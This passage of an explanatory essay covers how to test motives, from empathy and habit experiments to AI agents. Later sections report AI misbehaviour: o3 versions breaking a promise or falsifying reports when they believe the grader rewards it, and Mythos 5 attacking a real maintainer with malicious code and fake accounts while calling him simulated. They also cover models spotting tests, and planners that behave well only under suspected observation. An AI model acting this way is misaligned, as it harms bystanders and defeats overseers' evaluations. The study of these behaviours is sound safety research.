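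The same flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can blame almost any refusal to help on the cost. A stricter test would raise the cost in small steps. If empathy produces concern, people who feel more empathy should keep helping up to a higher cost, even when they can easily leave.

### Distressing memories and merged selves

Leaving the room may not end someone's distress. People who feel strong empathy might expect to keep thinking about Elaine after they go home, as most of us would if we left our own mother in serious trouble. They would then help for a selfish reason whether or not they could leave. In the formula, d would be 2 in both conditions, so someone with an alpha of zero would take the mild shocks either way.

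In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested whether a wish to end one's own distress explains helping. They varied how easily participants thought they could escape the distress psychologically. Empathy was associated with helping even when participants believed they could escape fairly easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that genuine concern explains behavior in these situations better than this wish does.

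People might also help for the selfish pleasure of sharing in the other person's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that examined this possibility. In the first, participants could help a young woman in need, but only some expected to hear afterwards whether her situation had improved. If people help for this pleasure, those who expect no news should have less reason to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Batson's experiments appear to count against each selfish explanation his group tested, though some researchers remain unconvinced.

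Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. They argued that people help those they feel at one with, and that empathy accompanies this feeling without causing the help. To measure oneness, they showed participants seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked them to choose the pair that best represented themselves and the other person. Participants also rated how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them.

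Batson's group answered with two experiments that corrected what they saw as flaws in the method, and again found that empathy contributed to helping. The critics replied in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that overlap between self and other explains costly help, and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help.

If helpers confused themselves with the other person, their help would be a kind of self-interest, just as a woman of 30 isn't being altruistic when she saves money for herself at 70. But someone who picks two overlapping circles to describe a relationship probably doesn't believe that she is the other person or will feel that person's pain. She may only mean that they are close or alike, and closeness could lead her to give the other's welfare more weight. In that case, oneness would explain where her concern comes from without showing that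 it is selfish.

### Repeating the Janet experiment

Most of these experiments had few participants, so a larger one makes their results more credible. William McAuliffe and colleagues fixed their plan in advance for a 2018 online study of 680 people, and they called the results "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. The study confirmed that people who feel empathy help more, but it did not establish that they do so for the other person's sake, since selfish explanations predict the same link.

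McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the Janet experiment with 280 undergraduates. Men as well as women took part, and the men read a note from "Mark". Participants told to imagine the writer's feelings reported more empathy, but neither this instruction nor the prospect of others knowing about a refusal significantly affected how many hours participants volunteered.

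In the replication, imagining the writer's feelings raised the hours by about 9%, but the 95% range ran from roughly 30% fewer hours to 70% more. This estimate is too imprecise to confirm the original effect or rule it out.

People who reported more empathy did volunteer more, and this link didn't differ detectably between private and public conditions. That agrees with the 1986 result, but it is weaker evidence than an effect of the instructions would be, because people already inclined to help may also have reported more sympathy. McCauley and colleagues call the replication "partially successful".

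McCauley and colleagues also compared participants with one another. People who strongly endorsed a principle of caring for others in need volunteered more, mainly when refusal would be private. People who liked to display their moral character volunteered more mainly when refusal would be public. The researchers interpret the first result as genuine concern and the second as a desire to avoid disapproval. The second interpretation is persuasive, but people who endorsed the principle may have helped because they thought they ought to, in which case they were following a norm.

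### Gods and norms

Many people believe in an all-knowing god who would see their decision even in a sealed envelope and might reward or punish them for it. If they also believe that punishment is more likely when they ignore someone they feel empathy for, they have a selfish reason to help Janet in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this a plausible explanation that no one has systematically explored. Researchers could begin by checking whether people who don't believe in such a god also help more in private when they feel empathy.

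Even if an experiment ruled out fear of divine punishment, people might still be helping because of a norm. Someone following the rule "help people in distress" would also help in secret and when free to leave. Batson reasoned that genuine concern was the remaining hypothesis once every known selfish explanation had failed. This follows only if concern and selfishness are the only possible motives. To separate concern from a norm, an experimenter would need a case where the norm requires an act that doesn't benefit the other person, or where benefiting them means breaking the norm.

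It can even be unclear whether a proposed motive is selfish. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, imagines a driver, Nate, who sees a woman trapped under a car and immediately wants to be the one who helps her. Nate's desire is about himself as well as her, but May counts it as altruistic because he can't get what he wants unless she benefits. On similar grounds, May argues that one of the supposedly selfish explanations Sober and Wilson offered for Batson's results conflicts with the view that all ultimate desires are selfish.

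### Making the outcome worthless

Habit researchers have developed a standard procedure, called outcome devaluation, for changing the value of an action's outcome. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works with rats.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats them.
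3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

In the last step, pressing the lever must not deliver pellets. If it did, the rat could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to press less, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, the rat can immediately press less only if it has learned that pressing brings pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. A rat that does this is pursuing a goal, while one that presses as much as before is acting out of habit, provided that it really has stopped wanting the pellets.

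Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used this test on 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days on the final reward schedule and the other spent seven. Before one test, each mouse drank as much as it wanted of the flavor it had worked for. Before another, it drank the other flavor, so the researchers could distinguish dislike of one flavor from being full.

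The researchers scored each mouse by dividing its presses after drinking the training flavor by its total presses in both tests. A mouse that pressed 20 times after drinking the training flavor and 60 times after drinking the other would score 20/80, or 0.25. A mouse that pressed equally regardless of which flavor it drank would score 0.5. Mice with brief training pressed much less after drinking their fill of the training flavor, while those with long training pressed about equally in both tests.

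In another test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. Mice with long training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in a brain region associated with habit, these mice again adjusted their pressing when its effect changed.

Devaluation can separate habits from goals, but it doesn't show whose benefit an agent is pursuing. If help becomes worthless to a partner who keeps playing tit for tat, a self-interested planner and an agent that values its partner's benefit with an alpha of 0.5 will both keep helping, because each still gains from the partner's cooperation.

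The experimenter therefore also has to remove the return and compare a powerless partner who benefits from help with one who doesn't. Of the four simplified agents, only the partner-valuer treats these two partners differently.

### Habits that researchers could not produce

This test has been much harder to use with people. In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practiced for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had practiced for one day. De Wit and colleagues later reported five failed attempts to produce this effect, two of them using Tricomi's task. At the time, Tricomi's study was the only published experiment to show that extensive practice makes people's actions habitual in this way.

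In another of their attempts, 74 students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist on that side. Some practiced each response only twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so pressing the pedal on that side no longer served any purpose. The students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing it.

Two later research teams also found no effect of longer training in Tricomi's task. But most people in both training groups hadn't clearly reduced their presses for the unwanted snack, so the teams concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people had still wanted the snack. Participants knew they didn't have to eat what they earned, and they might have been saving it for later or trying to get a good score.

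Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, a message announced a crisis, after which each gold bar would reduce the participant's earnings. Of the 107 students, 66% clearly shifted away from the gold bars, and most of the others also adjusted to some extent. Longer training didn't make people more habitual. The share who clearly adjusted was 56% after one day of training and 77% after three, possibly because those with more practice understood the task better.

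Participants who still found the devalued reward relatively appealing changed their behavior less (a correlation of 0.32). The two earlier teams' data showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Some people who had seemed to act out of habit were therefore probably still pursuing something they wanted. But the correlations are modest, so weak devaluation is unlikely to explain all the differences between participants.

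People may also form habits but suppress them when they have time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training and then tested them under time pressure. Participants controlled a character who contacted four organizations, each by phone or by bicycle, and was rewarded with scenes of nature or people. After training, one kind of scene lost its value for one group, so participants had to stop contacting the organizations that led to it. For the other group, two organizations changed how they wanted the character to contact them.

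When the required response changed, people often made the old one if they had less than half a second to prepare, but did so much less often with more time. When a reward lost its value, pointless responses for it did not become rarer with more time. After Rafei and colleagues accounted for people's tendency to hold back when rushed, they found only a small decline in these responses. How habitual the behavior looked after the same training therefore depended on the test.

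Some participants had also forgotten which organization led to which scene. Average accuracy in recalling these pairings fell from 93% at the start to 79% by the last session, although the researchers corrected mistakes before the final test. Participants who remembered less tended to distinguish less between the valuable and worthless rewards. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to can't adjust when that outcome loses its value, however much they care about the outcome.

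### What the subject believes

All of these experiments depend on an assumption about what subjects believe, because changing the facts affects a subject's motives only if the subject's beliefs change too. Participants in the Janet experiment had to believe that their refusal would be secret, and those watching Elaine had to believe that leaving would end their distress. In a devaluation experiment, subjects need to know what their action produces and that this outcome has become worthless.

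Suppose an experimenter tells a self-interested planner that its partner can no longer retaliate and will cooperate no matter what. The planner has to choose at the start between cooperating and defecting for the whole match, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. It thinks there is a probability q that the partner can in fact still play tit for tat. Cooperating earns 20 in either case. Defecting earns 3 if the partner can retaliate and 30 if it can't, for an average of

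3q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 27q.

Cooperating is better when q, the planner's doubt about the instructions, is above 10/27, or about 37%. A planner with that much doubt cooperates with a powerless partner for entirely selfish reasons, and an experimenter who assumes it believed the instructions would wrongly conclude that it values the partner.

Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they believed. McCauley and colleagues did so and found that those most suspicious of the Janet experiment volunteered about a third fewer hours, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Such answers are useful but not decisive, because people may not admit their suspicions or may form them only when asked.

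Another approach is to study subjects who probably don't have the complicating beliefs. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. They do this without a reward, and there is some evidence that rewarding them makes them less willing to help later, which would be surprising if they helped only to get rewards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, children this young are unlikely to be managing their reputations in any sophisticated way, but they may still want approval, or may have learned to help because adults rewarded them for it.

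## Testing an artificial agent before stakes or power change

A developer can put the same AI agent through many versions of one situation, resetting it to the same state before each one. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember the last experiment. Suppose an agent has cooperated throughout a long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Its screen has always shown the label "regular partner", and every partner with that label could respond to its moves. The developer wants to know how the agent will treat a partner who can't respond.

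### A worked example

In each of three tests, the agent learns that its partner will now cooperate whatever the agent does. One test removes the label. The other two keep it, but in the last, the agent's help is worthless to the partner, although the agent still loses 1 by helping. The table shows the moves of the four simplified agents, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Agent | No retaliation, no label | No retaliation, label shown | No retaliation, label shown, help worthless |
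|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | C | C | C |
| Cue-follower | D | C | C |
| Self-interested planner | D | D | D |
| Partner-valuer (alpha = 0.5) | C | C | D |

The copier always cooperates because its partner has just cooperated. The cue-follower checks only for the label, so it cooperates when the label is present, even if its help achieves nothing, and defects when the label is missing. The planner defects every time because defecting now has no later consequences. Helping changes the partner-valuer's utility by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 when the partner benefits and by 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 when the partner doesn't, so it stops helping only when its help has no benefit.

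The first and last columns would be enough to tell these four agents apart, but they differ in both the label and the value of the help. If an agent cooperated in one and defected in the other, either difference could be the reason. The middle column differs from each of them in only one way.

An agent that scored DCD would help only labeled partners, and only when they benefited, so its concern for others would depend on the label. An agent following the norm "return favors" would score CCC, like the copier. One following the norm "look after anyone in your power" might score CCD. The tests can show what an agent's help depends on, but they cannot always distinguish a norm about other people's welfare from a cooperative goal.

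Raising c changes the results for agents that weigh the cost. The table lists each agent's three moves in the same order as before, with b still at 3 wherever help is useful.

| Cost of helping | Planner | Partner-valuer, alpha = 0.2 | Partner-valuer, alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | DDD | CCD | CCD |
| 1 | DDD | DDD | CCD |
| 2 | DDD | DDD | DDD |

At a cost of 2, even the agent with an alpha of 0.5 looks like a planner. A developer who tested it only at a cost of 1 would wrongly expect it to keep helping when the stakes rose. Raising the cost in small steps, as in the stricter test of empathy, would avoid this mistake. The cost at which the agent stops helping, divided by b, gives its alpha. Raising the cost never stops the copier or the cue-follower, because their rules don't depend on it.

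"Higher stakes" can also mean that costs and benefits rise together. If b were 3,000 and c were 1,000, all four agents would make the same moves as when b is 3 and c is 1, because the partner-valuer's choice depends only on whether alpha exceeds c/b.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, has the power to reward and penalize. As long as the grader rewards what users ask for, a model whose goal is a high score will behave like one whose goal is to do what users ask. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that later versions of one model more often did what they believed their grader would reward.

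Models can recognize the obvious method, putting the grader's preferences in the prompt, as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and wrote its code the way users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world where the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Any difference in how the copies then behaved showed how far the model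 sided with the grader.

The preferences had to conflict because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want that style too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's leaning.

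They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
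|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might have called it trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. In coding tasks, where the conflict was only about style, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on, though unevenly across tasks. Its behavior changed little in conflicts between the other parties.

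The late version behaved much like a self-interested planner whose payoff is its score. But the experiment changed what the powerful party wanted and left its power in place. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that, like Mallen's schemer, seeks it for another purpose, because both follow the grader while it is watching. The two could behave very differently once the grader had no influence over them.

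The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief, or the model may not recall the belief when it matters. If the two copies of a new model behaved the same, that could mean the model wasn't trying to satisfy the grader, or that the documents hadn't worked.

### Language models in repeated games

Repeated games are an easy way to try out parts of the worked example. How a model plays for points is weak evidence of how it would treat people, but these experiments show which details can spoil a test.

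An agent that knows which round is last can defect in that round without facing retaliation, but it still has a partner it could help. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models under this condition. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and every move so far, and labeled the options with randomly assigned neutral letters. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time at first, stayed above 54% through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 began close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

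A planner would behave like Gemini 3 Pro, but so would a model that had learned from its training text that players defect in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation in itself, but notes that it may just not apply the usual reasoning about last rounds. A copier or a norm-follower could also produce Opus 4.6's record. The experiment did not vary what cooperation was worth to the partner, so it cannot separate these explanations.

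Like the students in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, a model that defects in the last round may still care about its partner. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 2 points less by cooperating and the partner gets 3 more, so the player needs an alpha (the weight it puts on the partner's payoff) above two thirds to cooperate. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point less by cooperating and the partner gets 4 more, so an alpha above one quarter is enough.

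A last round removes the threat of retaliation only for players who know it is the last. An early release of a benchmark by Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun compared models' cooperation with the prediction for players who know when the game will end. When they checked the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds but the models had not been told this in their prompts. They withdraw the comparison in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). The models had cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15, but nothing in their prompts ruled out retaliation after that round.

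Pechon-Elkins and Chun found another error that anyone running such tests could make. A limit on response length had left some models with empty answers, which the program silently replaced with fixed moves. Some of the recorded behavior therefore came from the software around the model, and a tester could not have detected this from the totals alone.

Another way to weaken retaliation is to keep changing the partner. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the models didn't show this drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

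These models may have ignored the possibility of retaliation, but the two versions of the game also differed in other ways. With changing partners, the model lost its record of earlier moves and played against an agent with no memory, so a model that copied its partner would have had nothing to copy. Blue always meant "cooperate", so a model that merely favored the word "blue" would look perfectly cooperative. Affonso avoids that problem by labeling the moves with random letters.

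Models may not respond to stakes in the way the worked example assumes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best moves unchanged for any player who cares only about the stated payoffs. But in 10,000 games with five models and five languages, cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. In prompts where every payoff was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

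Suppose a model helps when the cost, c, is 1 and stops when c is 1,000. The cost may have outweighed its concern for its partner, or it may have reacted to the size of the number. Multiplying the benefit, b, by 1,000 as well would help to show which, because it restores the original ratio of cost to benefit. If the model still stopped, that ratio couldn't be the reason.

Some tests vary whether others will learn what the agent chose. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran one-round games and told models either that future partners would see their choice or that it was anonymous, much as Batson's group varied whether Janet would hear of a refusal. They also found that a brief reminder to maximize total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more. The reminder gave the models no new reason to care about the partner, so some may have defected without it because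 they were looking only one round ahead.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet, and AISI had turned off some safety filters. During one test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

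During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it really believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access, with another program simulating responses from websites and tools.

On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the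 situation.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But the clarifications didn't lower its attack rate. Given all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where preparing a further attack counted as continuing.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced this, to three runs in 25, which is still alarming. Facts about who would be harmed had made no difference to Mythos 5's conduct, though an agent that gave the maintainer's welfare much weight should have responded to them. The model's restraint, when it showed any, therefore looks more like following instructions than concern for the maintainer, although the heading might also have made it suspect a test.

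Mythos 5's visible reasoning suggests a habit of reaching convenient conclusions. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, even though many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They suggest that training may have favored reasoning that allows a model to finish its task, but call their evidence for this indirect. Anthropic found a similar tendency in a separate set of incidents, where Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

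Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

### What to make of a model's answers

The replay shows why it isn't enough for a developer to ask an agent how it would treat a partner who couldn't retaliate, even if the answer is good. Someone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have heard that it was harmful and out of bounds, and might reasonably have expected the model to stop.

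The answer and the attack came from the same model with the same summary, but in different situations. One possible explanation, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, is that training shaped how the model answers questions about ethics without having the same effect on how it acts during a long, difficult task. When an agent with a record of cooperation says "I value my partner," several different motives could explain the statement, just as they could explain the cooperation.

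In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, its answers more often described the maintainer as simulated, though it had found no good evidence for this. An answer given before a task may therefore not describe the belief the model acts on later. This matters for tests of motives because an agent that defects against a partner it considers unreal might have treated a real one differently.

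The answers are still useful. They show that Mythos 5 had enough information in the summary, and enough understanding, to work out that an attack would hurt someone. And if a model answered that it would exploit a powerless partner, a developer would have good reason to take the answer seriously.

Reading a model's reasoning while it acts avoids some of these problems, since the reasoning comes from the same situation as the action. But in the replay, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, a reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the model considered the harm and dismissed it or never considered it.

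### Tests that the agent sees through

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises where a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 probably scored zero for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as expecting the attack to fail, so it might behave differently if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested for alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from recognizing the test.

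A model's suspicion that its situation is fake can also make it look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. Perhaps it would have been more careful if it had believed it could hurt someone. But Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, so a model can be wrong that nobody is at risk, and that belief is a poor reason to disregard its behavior.

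Like the planner that doubted its partner was powerless, a planner that suspects a test may cooperate for selfish reasons. How much suspicion this takes depends on the stakes. Suppose the planner gains G by exploiting a partner who is truly powerless, but loses L, perhaps through retraining, if the situation turns out to be a test. If q is the probability it assigns to a test, it cooperates when qL > (1 − q)G, or

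q > G/(G + L).

With L at 100 and a gain of 1, the planner cooperates if it sees just over a 1% chance that it is in a test. With a gain of 1,000, it cooperates only if it is more than 91% sure. A planner that considers a test and reality equally likely would therefore pass every low-stakes trial and defect when the gain from defecting was large.

The developer could offer a larger gain in the test, but real power is hard to simulate. A simulated company or government has to respond convincingly to whatever the agent tries, and an unguarded prize may seem stranger the more valuable it is. AISI acknowledges that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. In another set of tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI did not conclude that they never would, because the models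 might have recognized the tests and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### How much a clean record can prove

Even if an agent believes every scenario is real, it may defect too rarely for a test to catch. If it defects with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no defections in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a defection rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate much above 1%.

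An agent that defects at a rate of one in a thousand would easily escape notice, because it would get through 300 trials without defecting about 74% of the time. If it then faced a million similar situations in use, it would defect in about a thousand of them.

The trials also have to be independent. Opus 5.5's clean record in the security exercises covers 300 runs, but these were 100 scenarios run three times each. If a model tended to do the same thing each time in the same scenario, the repeats would add little. At the extreme, if they added nothing, the record would amount to 100 trials and rule out only rates above about 3%.

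The calculation applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose an agent always exploits a partner who has lost all power, but such partners turn up in only one of every 10,000 encounters. A random sample of 300 encounters would miss them 97% of the time. If the developer sampled only encounters in which partners could retaliate, even a million trials without exploitation would not show how the agent treats partners who can't. A few trials with powerless partners would be more useful than thousands more with partners who can retaliate.

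### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These might reveal a motive, or a suspicion of being tested, that the model's words and actions don't. Højmark and colleagues summarize several such findings that Anthropic published in 2026. In one, a monitor found signs in the activations that Claude Opus 4.8 was considering a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. It found these signs even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

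Simple classifiers trained on Claude Fable 5's activations could tell training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder, and the distinction grew during training. Anthropic then altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of a grader, a technique called steering. The model's behavior changed and it earned less reward. Steering gives stronger evidence than the classifiers because it shows that changing the representation changes what the model does, while a classifier can detect information the model never uses. The lower reward is harder to interpret, since steering might also have interfered with the model's understanding of the task.

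Internal evidence could also help show what an agent believes. Stewart Slocum and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's internal representations of facts taught through synthetic documents were close to those of facts it had learned normally. A developer could use a similar comparison to check whether an agent believes that its partner is powerless. Tim Hua and colleagues have studied steering as a way to make models that recognize evaluations behave as they would in actual use. If a model cooperated without steering but defected with it, its earlier cooperation would be much less reassuring.

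An agent can represent its partner's welfare without caring about it. A self-interested agent may need to work out what its partner gains or loses to predict whether the partner will retaliate. A classifier could therefore find the partner's payoff represented both in this agent and in one that values the partner's welfare. The two agents differ in how that information affects their choices when the partner can't retaliate.

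Steering could in principle test this directly. Researchers would give the agent a partner who benefits from help but can't retaliate, then suppress the agent's representation of that benefit. The partner-valuer should switch from cooperating to defecting, while the copier and the cue-follower keep cooperating and the planner keeps defecting. This would have the same effect as making the help worthless, but without a strange new instruction that might arouse suspicion. It would work only if researchers could find the right representation and change it without disturbing anything else. Højmark and colleagues warn that steering, like training on documents, may have unintended effects on the model. To check for these, researchers could apply the same steering when the agent has a tit-for-tat partner, who can retaliate, and a high chance of another round. All four agents should keep cooperating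 in that case, so a change in behavior would suggest that the steering had disrupted something other than concern for the partner.
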